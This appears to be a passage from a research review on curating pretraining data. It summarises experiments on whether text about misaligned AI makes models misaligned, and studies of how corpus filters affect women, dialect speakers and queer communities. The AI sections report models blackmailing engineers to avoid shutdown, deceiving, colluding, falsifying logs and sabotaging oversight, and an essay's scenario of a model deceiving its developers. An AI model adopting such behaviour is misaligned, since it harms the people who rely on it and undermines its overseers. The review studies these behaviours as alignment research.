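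Their scoring scale also handles crisis subjects awkwardly. A woman's account of how she stopped hurting herself could score 3 for mentioning self-harm, and would then become a lesson for schoolchildren. The model would learn from many calm explanations of self-harm but few first-hand accounts, although its users' messages will look more like those accounts.

Applying a single rule to the whole subject is therefore probably a mistake. Pages about suicide include instructions for lethal methods, posts urging someone to go through with it, and conversations in which a stranger talks someone out of it. The evidence on technical knowledge supports deleting the instructions, and the evidence on harmful speech supports rewriting or labelling the encouragement. The supportive conversations are worth keeping as they are, though this rests on argument alone. Researchers could test it by training models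 on data treated in each of these three ways and asking clinicians to rate the models' replies to realistic messages, including some that don't mention suicide directly.

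## Can text about how AI systems behave change how a model behaves?

Web text contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive people, seize power or resist shutdown, from science fiction to research papers on AI safety. A base model trained on these accounts learns what usually comes next in a text about an AI system. If it continues a conversation in which an "AI assistant" faces a difficult choice, it may reproduce the behaviour they describe. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where a misaligned model is one that tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Experiments show that training on text about AI systems changes how a model answers questions about similar situations. The effect on how it behaves in realistic conversations and tasks is much less consistent and depends heavily on post-training.

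### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on the unfiltered corpus. For another, they deleted documents about AI and documents that mention intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, in a negative light. They replaced the deleted text, 9.3% of the pretraining data, by repeating documents that remained.

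The other two models trained on the full corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents included news articles, research papers and film summaries, each describing an AI system in a high-stakes situation. The AI system behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's, and the documents explain why it rejected the alternative.

To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, an AI system designing its successor can either give it the goals that the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI system's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each version. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbook material and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends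 to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
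| Bad examples added in a short final stage | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Good examples added in a short final stage | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

Adding good examples throughout training cut the base model's rate from 45% to 9% on the matched questions and from 40% to 6% on the held-out ones. The model had therefore learned more than the right answers to particular scenarios. However, the held-out questions had the same format and author as the matched ones and covered much the same subjects, so this is fairly narrow generalisation.

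Removing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered training data contained hardly any examples of AI systems in high-stakes situations, while the good examples often describe an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it. The filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the fall from 45% to 31% doesn't show how much harm stories of misbehaving AI systems do by themselves. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering particular material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

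All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The benefit was smaller afterwards but did not disappear. The model trained with good examples throughout chose the misaligned option 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on the corpus as found. With a prompt describing the models as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, the rates were 9% and 34%.

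Oddly, the model with bad examples throughout was less misaligned after post-training than the model trained on the corpus as found (27% and 35%), though it had been slightly more misaligned before (51% and 45%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li, Chen and colleagues found with toxic text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's misalignment had already fallen sharply at the start of midtraining, when its training data still contained the same share of bad examples. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up, but they had the resources for only one run per condition, and their margins of error cover differences between prompts, not between training runs. Bad examples added late did leave the post-trained models more misaligned, at about 45%.

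Timing also mattered for the good examples. The late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth as many as the full version, and had larger effects on the base model. Tice and colleagues conclude that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit. After post-training, midtraining alone produced about four-fifths of the full reduction when the prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but only half without such a prompt.

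Two other results make the method look less impressive. The public Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters, trained by ordinary methods on about ten times as much text, chose the misaligned option 15% of the time on the matched questions, so ordinary training can achieve nearly the same score. Adding the good examples throughout training also lowered the average score on seven ability benchmarks from 49% to 45%, and accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Adding them late lowered the average to 47%. Scores may vary by a few points between training runs anyway, but a developer would want to know what caused the 11-point drop before using the method.

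### From scenario questions to chats and agents

Models of this size can't do long tasks with software tools, so Tice and colleagues could test only which option a model picks. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* extended the test to a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good examples, or about 340 million tokens. A second copy trained on the same number of bad examples, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

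On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences between the three models were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three scored much better. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

On seven chat tests, the differences mostly disappeared. These tests covered deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, blackmail, sabotage of human oversight, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, and other behaviour. The model trained on good examples did better on the blackmail test, and the model trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well as the third model on every test. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may help, whether the AI systems in them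 behave well or badly.

In the agent tests, the models could break rules secretly or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The three models' average results across these tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on good examples was the most aligned on tests of collusion and falsified logs, but the least aligned on a test that involved checking long documents.

The two experiments agree on the scenario questions, so the disagreement is about how much those questions reveal. Several differences in design could also have weakened the effect in OpenAI's experiment:

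- OpenAI used 340 million synthetic tokens after pretraining, while Tice and colleagues' main models read 5.5 billion spread throughout. This probably isn't enough to explain the difference, because Tice and colleagues also got large effects from 500 million tokens added late.
- OpenAI trained on the synthetic documents alone at this stage. Tice and colleagues always mixed them with other text.
- Tice and colleagues' post-training included about 176,000 safety examples and no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. OpenAI's included that reinforcement learning and no safety examples.
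- OpenAI's models reasoned before they answered, while Tice and colleagues' had to respond with a single letter.
- OpenAI's models were already well aligned on the scenario questions, which left less room for improvement.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. OpenAI also notes that such documents might make a model better at detecting when it is being tested, which would improve its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

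### Documents that explain the reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, got more encouraging results with different documents. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to gaps in post-training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered work with software tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more in a related sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

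They therefore trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, together with fictional stories about AI systems that act as it describes. The stories narrated the AI character's reasoning as well as its actions. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. With a large set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

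The improvement also survived reinforcement learning, and alignment continued to improve during it. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning tasks that target harmful behaviour, whereas OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct reasoning and did not reward the model for retaining what the documents had taught it. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

Tice and colleagues, by contrast, had little success with fiction. They added well-behaved AI characters to public-domain novels, such as a loyal AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*, but these stories worked much less well than documents about high-stakes choices. Most of each story was about something other than AI, and a model of 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to generalise from them. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of their own stories matter, and any stories about kind and ethical AI systems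 might have worked just as well.

In another experiment, they found that explaining the reasons for good conduct worked better than giving examples alone. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI system declines to misbehave in situations much like the tests, and the average misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. It fell to about 1% with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a *user* on an ethical dilemma, although these were much less like the tests. The experiment used chat transcripts for fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that pretraining documents would work equally well, but it supports including reasons in both kinds of text.

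Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it made many other changes too, so the improvement in those models doesn't show how much effect the documents had. Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

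### When later examples conflict with the documents

Model spec midtraining, a method from May 2026, uses documents to influence what a model learns from later examples. A developer writes a specification of how the model should behave, trains the base model on documents that explain it, and then fine-tunes on examples of the behaviour. The developer hopes the model will learn from the documents why it should behave this way, and so apply the right principle in situations that the examples don't cover.

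The method's developers reported that Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, misbehaved 68% of the time in agent tests like Anthropic's. Fine-tuning on examples lowered this to 48%, and training on documents before the examples lowered it to 5%. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) retested the published models and found rates of 67%, 48% and 3%, so the main result was replicated.

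They then replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that violated the specification, and misbehaviour in their own version of the model rose from 6% to 31%. This was still well below the 65% they got without the documents, but when 20% of the examples were bad, the model misbehaved as often as if it had received no alignment training. In the original paper, misbehaviour rose less as the share of bad examples grew, but it was already about 50% with none, so it had little room to rise.

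Baines and colleagues also checked whether documents really change what a model learns from examples. Documents might simply make a model favour some value whatever examples follow. Let T be how strongly a model shows the value, with D for documents and E for examples. The part of the effect that comes from combining them is

T(D and E) − T(E only) − T(D only) + T(neither).

Baines and colleagues tested whether documents and examples together change a model's behaviour by more than the sum of their separate effects. The documents presented a value, either affordability or support for America, as the reason for liking cream cheese, and the examples showed only the liking. For instance, if a model showed the value 50% of the time with neither, 60% with documents only, 55% with examples only and 80% with both, the separate gains would be 10 and 5 points and the combined gain 30, which is 15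 points more than their sum. Across six models and two values, this extra effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five.

A larger test used an invented world in which AI clerks assign voyages to trading crews. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that shares work out fairly, and another described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, was trained on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, counting repeats. It was then trained on 8,192 examples in which both rules pick the same crew, so the examples did not show which rule to follow. When the rules later disagreed, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the other documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

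Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter cut the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%. Baines and colleagues stress how small this change is beside 190 million tokens of documents. But the other 98% of the examples never show the two rules in conflict, so the 164 were the only examples of what to do when they disagree. As with a backdoor trigger, the effect depends on the share of examples in the relevant context, which here was 100%.

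This is still a problem for developers, because their post-training data probably contains some examples that reward the wrong behaviour. They would not discover the problem by talking to the model, because the altered model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Baines and colleagues' results also suggest why the effect faded in OpenAI's experiment. In a smaller model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

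The documents were only moderately useful for rules that the examples never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised compliance with these two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents containing worked cases for these clauses with general descriptions. A developer can't write worked cases for every future situation, so this is a serious limitation. But the study's main setting is simple and fictional, most conditions had only one run, and AI companies may have better unpublished methods.

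### Giving the assistant a voice from the start

All the documents discussed so far describe AI systems from outside or tell stories about them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added the assistant's own voice to ordinary web pages. At a random point in a page, they inserted a special marker and a first-person comment, averaging 53 tokens, assessing the preceding text against a written constitution. They added comments to about 10% of documents, half of that text harmful and half harmless, which increased the size of the corpus by only 0.55%.

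The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models and only at the end for others. Both groups were trained to predict exactly the same text, which makes this a cleaner test of timing than Tice and colleagues' experiment, where the late models received a tenth as many synthetic tokens. All the models then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, written in the same voice as the comments.

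Minder and colleagues tested the models' values with moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI system discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. The model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. Adding the comments only at the end of training brought no improvement. However, late comments worked at least as well as early ones at making models resist prompts designed to get around safety training.

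On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens to 19 points in the larger one. Minder and colleagues think this suggests that small experiments underestimate the method. But one run at each of two sizes can't establish a trend, and assigning probabilities to two options without writing anything is very different from working as an agent.

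The benefit also depended on post-training. When Minder and colleagues replaced the matching conversations with ordinary answers to the same prompts, the improvement on the dilemmas disappeared. They describe post-training as binding the assistant to a persona, or consistent character, that the model learned earlier. If they are right, a developer who changes the pretraining corpus has to design post-training data to match. Further training on chemistry lessons made every model less aligned, but the models with early comments kept their lead on values. Mixing in one of the original safety examples for every 20 chemistry examples restored most of the lost alignment.

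This evidence for starting early conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that documents added late in training can produce most of the effect. The two methods differ in too many ways for either result to settle whether starting early is better. A developer would probably start with midtraining, which takes much less compute to repeat, and change the whole corpus only if tests of the model's actual behaviour showed a further gain.

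### Could a model recognise the text as staged?

An online essay, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that these methods may work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. A capable model could learn to tell synthetic documents from real ones, because nothing else in the corpus refers to the events in the synthetic ones. It would also know from genuine text that developers worry about controlling AI. The essay suggests that the character that best fits both facts may be the fictional child who rebels after discovering that its parents raised it on a false picture of the world. A model that adopted this character might deceive its developers, and the problem could be hard to notice. The essay calls its argument speculative.

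One commenter replied to the essay that developers don't have to lie. They could tell the model that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose, which the author agreed would take little effort and be worth doing. The commenter also cited a 2025 experiment in which the apparent reliability of a source made little difference to how well models absorbed synthetic documents. The author answered that planted beliefs were also fragile in that experiment when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The experiment used about 20 million tokens, whereas Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion.

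Another commenter doubted that a base model would know enough about its own situation to resent anything during pretraining. By the time it did, the commenter argued, the documents would already have given post-training a good starting point. Developers also use synthetic text for many other purposes, so the model would have no obvious reason to single out the documents about alignment. The author replied that, unlike synthetic mathematics, invented reports about AI systems misrepresent the world.

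None of the experiments found the distrust that the essay predicts, but none looked for it in a model capable enough to test the idea. The objection applies most strongly to documents that pose as real news or research, as many of Tice and colleagues' do. It is weaker against Anthropic's stories, which are clearly fictional, and against Minder and colleagues' comments, which a marker separates from the surrounding page. Developers could avoid the problem by upsampling real documents that portray AI systems or their makers favourably, but both the second commenter and the essay's author suspect that too few exist.

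## What happens to groups of people when a corpus is filtered?

In 2022 OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2, and found that this had cut images of women more than images of men. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company set its filters to catch almost everything forbidden, even if that meant deleting harmless pictures, because it is easier to add something to a model later than to remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of captioned images, and most of the deleted images contained nothing forbidden.

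To test the filters, OpenAI trained an earlier image generator, GLIDE, once with filtering and once without. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. In the captions, filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original pictures may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

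If the two words had been equally common before filtering, these cuts would lower "woman" from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. That drop seems too small to make female executives nearly disappear, so either the filters removed more in some contexts than in others or the model amplified the imbalance.

OpenAI's repair was to give the surviving images different weights in training. Its example is a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats then make up two-thirds of what is left, and counting the loss on every dog twice restores the balance. To avoid having to choose such categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave the image the weight

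w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so each dog gets a weight of 1/2 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5. Each cat gets 1/2 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75, so a dog counts twice as much as a cat. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak so that it would learn broad categories and not the filter's exact rule. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%.

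Reweighting only undoes what the filter did. The unfiltered model already drew mostly male executives, so the reweighted one probably would too. Weights, like labels, also can't supply missing material, such as pictures of female swimmers if the filter deleted them all.

### Text by a group and text about it

Filtering a corpus can remove both text written by members of a group and text written about them. For example, a filter that prefers standard English may delete a letter about growing tomatoes written in a minority dialect, which gives the model less practice at reading that dialect. A newspaper article in standard English about the dialect's speakers, probably by someone outside the group, would help the model learn about them, but a list of banned words may delete the article if it quotes an insult. Some text is both by and about a group, such as a drag performer's joke that uses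 a reclaimed slur, and either kind of filter could remove it.

### Quality filters and who is writing

Quality filters mostly affect text written by a group, because they keep writing that resembles a chosen standard. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas.

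Each effect was small. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores were 1 point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. But the effects add up, and by these estimates a newspaper from a fully urban area where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points more than one from a fully rural area where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. All the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

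An article's subject mattered much more. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. A high score also did not indicate accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on a much broader sample of 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on a page. One filter, the set of rules used for the language model Gopher, checks a page's length, repetition, symbols and common words. It removed 31% of pages from sites in eastern Asia and 26% from sites in northern Europe. The gap between occupations was wider, with 42% removed for jewellery designers and 16% for counsellors. Many pages on fashion and shopping consist of product names and depend on pictures, so they resemble the poor prose that filters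 are meant to remove. Lucy and colleagues also found that software for detecting English can discard English pages from countries where it isn't the main language, because the software assumes that each page has only one language.

The filters in both studies select a particular kind of writing, and a group loses more text the more its writing differs from that kind. A developer could therefore exclude people without using any information about who they are.

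### African American Language in twelve corpora

African American Language is a variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans use. It has its own grammar, in which "he be driving" describes a habit. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to look for it in 12 public training corpora. It made up from 0.007% of documents in RedPajama to 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. The figure was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which the study included as a baseline because it keeps only educational text.

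Deas and colleagues conclude that African American Language is underrepresented compared with the US population. This comparison is loose, because many Black Americans write in mainstream English online. Two versions of C4, a widely used web corpus, give clearer evidence about filtering. C4's developers deleted every page containing a word from a block list of mostly sexual terms, and other researchers later released a version without this step. By Deas and colleagues' counts, the block list removed about 37% of the documents classified as African American Language, compared with about 8% of all documents.

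These figures depend on a classifier developed for tweets, which did poorly on web pages. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4. They found features of the variety in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a 50–60% probability of containing it, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the texts without them were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true shares may therefore be even lower, unless the classifier also missed many documents that do contain the variety.

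Much of the genuine-looking text was a poor guide to how people speak. Annotators judged 51% of the filtered C4 texts with features of the variety unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts, with slogans such as "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the documents that the classifier found in filtered C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators also judged 29% of texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 25% likely to reinforce stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on these two questions, so both figures are rough. Reweighting such documents using OpenAI's method would mostly train a model on more lyrics and slogans.

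Deas and colleagues then compared how 16 filters scored RedPajama-v2 texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Thirteen favoured White Mainstream English, including filters for language and toxicity. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as part of their standard, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little African American Language.

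This result is weaker than it looks, because Deas and colleagues chose the texts with the same classifier, at a confidence of at least 80%. In that range, the annotators had found real features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 texts, so the filters may have been rejecting keyword lists as much as dialect. As a check on texts of known origin, 11 of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of real conversations in African American Language over tweets and lyrics. But such transcripts are rare on the web, and Deas and colleagues suggest that a developer's choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

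### Harm filters and who the text is about

Filters for harmful content are more likely to remove text by or about minorities than other text. They are usually a list of banned words or a toxicity classifier trained on comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, explain how those labels can mislead a classifier. Labellers unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat words such as "gay" or "Muslim" as signs of toxicity even in harmless text.

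Xu and colleagues studied ways of making an already trained model less toxic, rather than ways of filtering its corpus. One method raised the model's perplexity on harmless tweets by a factor of 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and 4.3 for those that mentioned minorities. Their explanation for the difference applies equally to a corpus filter trained on the same kind of labels.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven corpus filters on samples of web pages and counted mentions of named people. They looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, an open database. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here broadly means people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

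| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list (Shutterstock) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Slur list (Hatebase) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (Perspective) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier (Dolma) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier (profanity-check) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
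| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters target harmful content, and four of them removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men of the same origin. The fifth, Perspective, removed so little that its removal rates hardly differed between groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women less visible in training data.

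Applying the sexual word list would slightly reduce women's share of mentions, from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filters removed far more text and had the opposite effect. The one based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages popular on Reddit, would raise women's share to 24.7%.

The quality filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more common in the remaining text. The rise described above therefore doesn't mean the quality filter protected women from abuse. The Wikipedia-based filter kept about nine in ten flagged sentences. A developer who relies on quality filtering to remove abuse would leave most of it in.

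### An audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci and Hardmeier's method covers only people notable enough to appear in Wikidata. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended it to words for genders and nationalities. They tested four corpus filters and three guardrails, which are models that check an assistant's prompts and answers and block unsafe ones. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged, for five of the groups they compared.

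| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase list | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
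| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

These rates are so high because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The table doesn't mean that the Shutterstock list would delete three-quarters of all text about transgender people.

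It also can't show which group loses more text overall. Suppose two groups have 1,000 mentions each. The filters flag 20 mentions of the first group, 10 of them through the Shutterstock list, and 10 mentions of the second, 8 of them through that list. The list's rate in the table would be 50% for the first group and 80% for the second, although the first group lost twice as many mentions. The earlier benchmark provides the missing information for women because it counted all mentions. For transgender people and Central Americans, the audit shows which systems react to text that some filter has already flagged, but not how much of each group's text the filters remove.

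The figures for Central Americans need particular caution because a batch of near-identical adult advertisements could produce rates above 95%. Such rates would be little evidence of how filters treat ordinary text about Guatemala or Honduras.

The audit shows that the word list causes most of the difference between groups. The Dolma classifier flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, while the Shutterstock list flagged them far more often. The guardrails' results also agreed more with the Shutterstock list's than with the other filters'. If the list often flags mentions of a group during pretraining, guardrails may therefore do the same when people use the finished model.

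Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. These percentages overstate how often the systems are wrong in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which they disagreed. The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about examining warts, which one student wanted to keep as health information. The students also wanted to remove some advertisements for sexual services that all four filters had let through, because the wording treated women as commodities. They kept other such advertisements so that sex workers would remain visible.

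### Queer slang and the quality filter

Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, found some evidence against blaming toxicity filters when a model handles a minority's language badly. They collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly), from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles. Volunteers, most of them confident that they understood queer slang, checked a sample.

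Dolma's toxicity classifier wrongly flagged 7.8% of these sentences, and a version of HateBERT trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged 31.2%. The errors affected both reclaimed slurs and drag slang, much of which began in Black and Latino communities.

Veloso and colleagues then measured how well a one-billion-parameter model trained on the Dolma corpus predicted sentences containing each slang term, and compared the results with the scores Dolma's filters gave those sentences. The model predicted a term worse when the quality filter gave lower scores to sentences containing it, while toxicity scores had no significant relationship with prediction. This suggests that the quality filter may remove more queer slang than the toxicity filter does.

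The evidence is only a correlation in one model. Being unusual and informal may make a sentence both hard to predict and likely to score badly on quality, even if the filter removed nothing. Testing whether filtering contributes would require training a second model on the same corpus without the quality filter. Still, quality filters removed far more text than toxicity classifiers did in Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark, so a developer worried about slang or dialect could reasonably check the quality filter first.

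### What the filters remove on purpose

The main defence of filtering is that it removes abuse aimed at the same groups. A model trained on unfiltered text would learn about transgender people partly from people who hate them. Deas and colleagues found that C4's block list lowered the proportion of dialect texts that annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyped. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark, the most frequently filtered occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, although it was not among their five most common occupations before filtering. Some of the gap between women and men therefore exists because the filter worked as its developers intended.

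Keeping more of a group's language could also mean keeping more hostility towards it. Veloso and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different corpora, and those that predicted queer slang better tended to do worse on a test of anti-queer bias, though this could be chance (p = 0.09). They suggest that much of the slang on the web comes from outsiders, some of them hostile. Consistent with this, when they trained a small model further on their own harmless examples, it predicted the slang better and its bias score fell for every queer community in the test.

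A smaller test by Veloso and colleagues gives the most direct evidence of the trade-off between removing abuse and keeping harmless text. They ran classifiers on 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences, all collected in the search for queer slang. Dolma's classifier caught 116 of the harmful sentences and wrongly flagged about 25 of the harmless ones. The HateBERT version caught 316 and wrongly flagged about 121.

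In a real corpus, the balance between harmful and harmless sentences removed depends on how common the abuse is. If harmless uses outnumber harmful ones by nine to one, the HateBERT version would remove about 80 harmful and 276 harmless sentences out of every 1,000. Dolma's classifier would remove about 29 harmful and 57 harmless ones, leaving 71 harmful sentences in the corpus. A developer could defend either choice, but most of the deleted text would be harmless in both cases.

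How much this loss matters to users is much less certain. Apart from OpenAI's pair of image models, none of these studies compared the same model trained with and without a filter. They measured what a corpus loses, or how well a model predicts a group's language, and neither shows how much worse an assistant's advice to members of that group becomes. The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that filters affect everyone equally, but too weak to conclude that an unfiltered corpus would serve minorities better.

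OpenAI later loosened its filters, which, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. DALL·E 3 had other protections, including ChatGPT's refusal of sensitive requests, so its training filter didn't have to stop everything. The developer of a model with public weights can't rely on such protections. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, even a 1.2% share of unsafe images raised the rate of unsafe outputs by about four percentage points, so loosening a filter to keep more pictures of women could make a model noticeably less safe.

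## Does giving a group more data change how the model treats it?

If a filter has removed much of the text by or about a group, developers can add more back, but whether this helps depends on what they want to change. More data can make a model more accurate for the group, for example at diagnosing its members' illnesses or understanding their dialect, though the improvement is often smaller than expected. The effect on stereotypes, such as the assumption that a nurse must be a woman, is harder to predict because it depends on what the data associates with the group. For example, adding jokes that mock a dialect's speakers would help a model understand the dialect but would also reinforce the stereotypes in the jokes.

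### How accuracy depends on a group's share

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for a model's average error on a group:

loss ≈ σ²(αn)^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ

Here n is the size of the whole dataset and α is the group's share of it, so αn is the number of examples from the group. The first term is the error that only data from the group can reduce, the second is the error that data from any group can reduce, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the first two terms shrink as data is added, and σ and τ set their scale.

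A model might predict exam results from hours of study at two schools, where an extra hour helps equally but the pupils start from different levels. Data from either school helps the model estimate the value of an extra hour, but it can estimate a school's starting level only from that school's own data.

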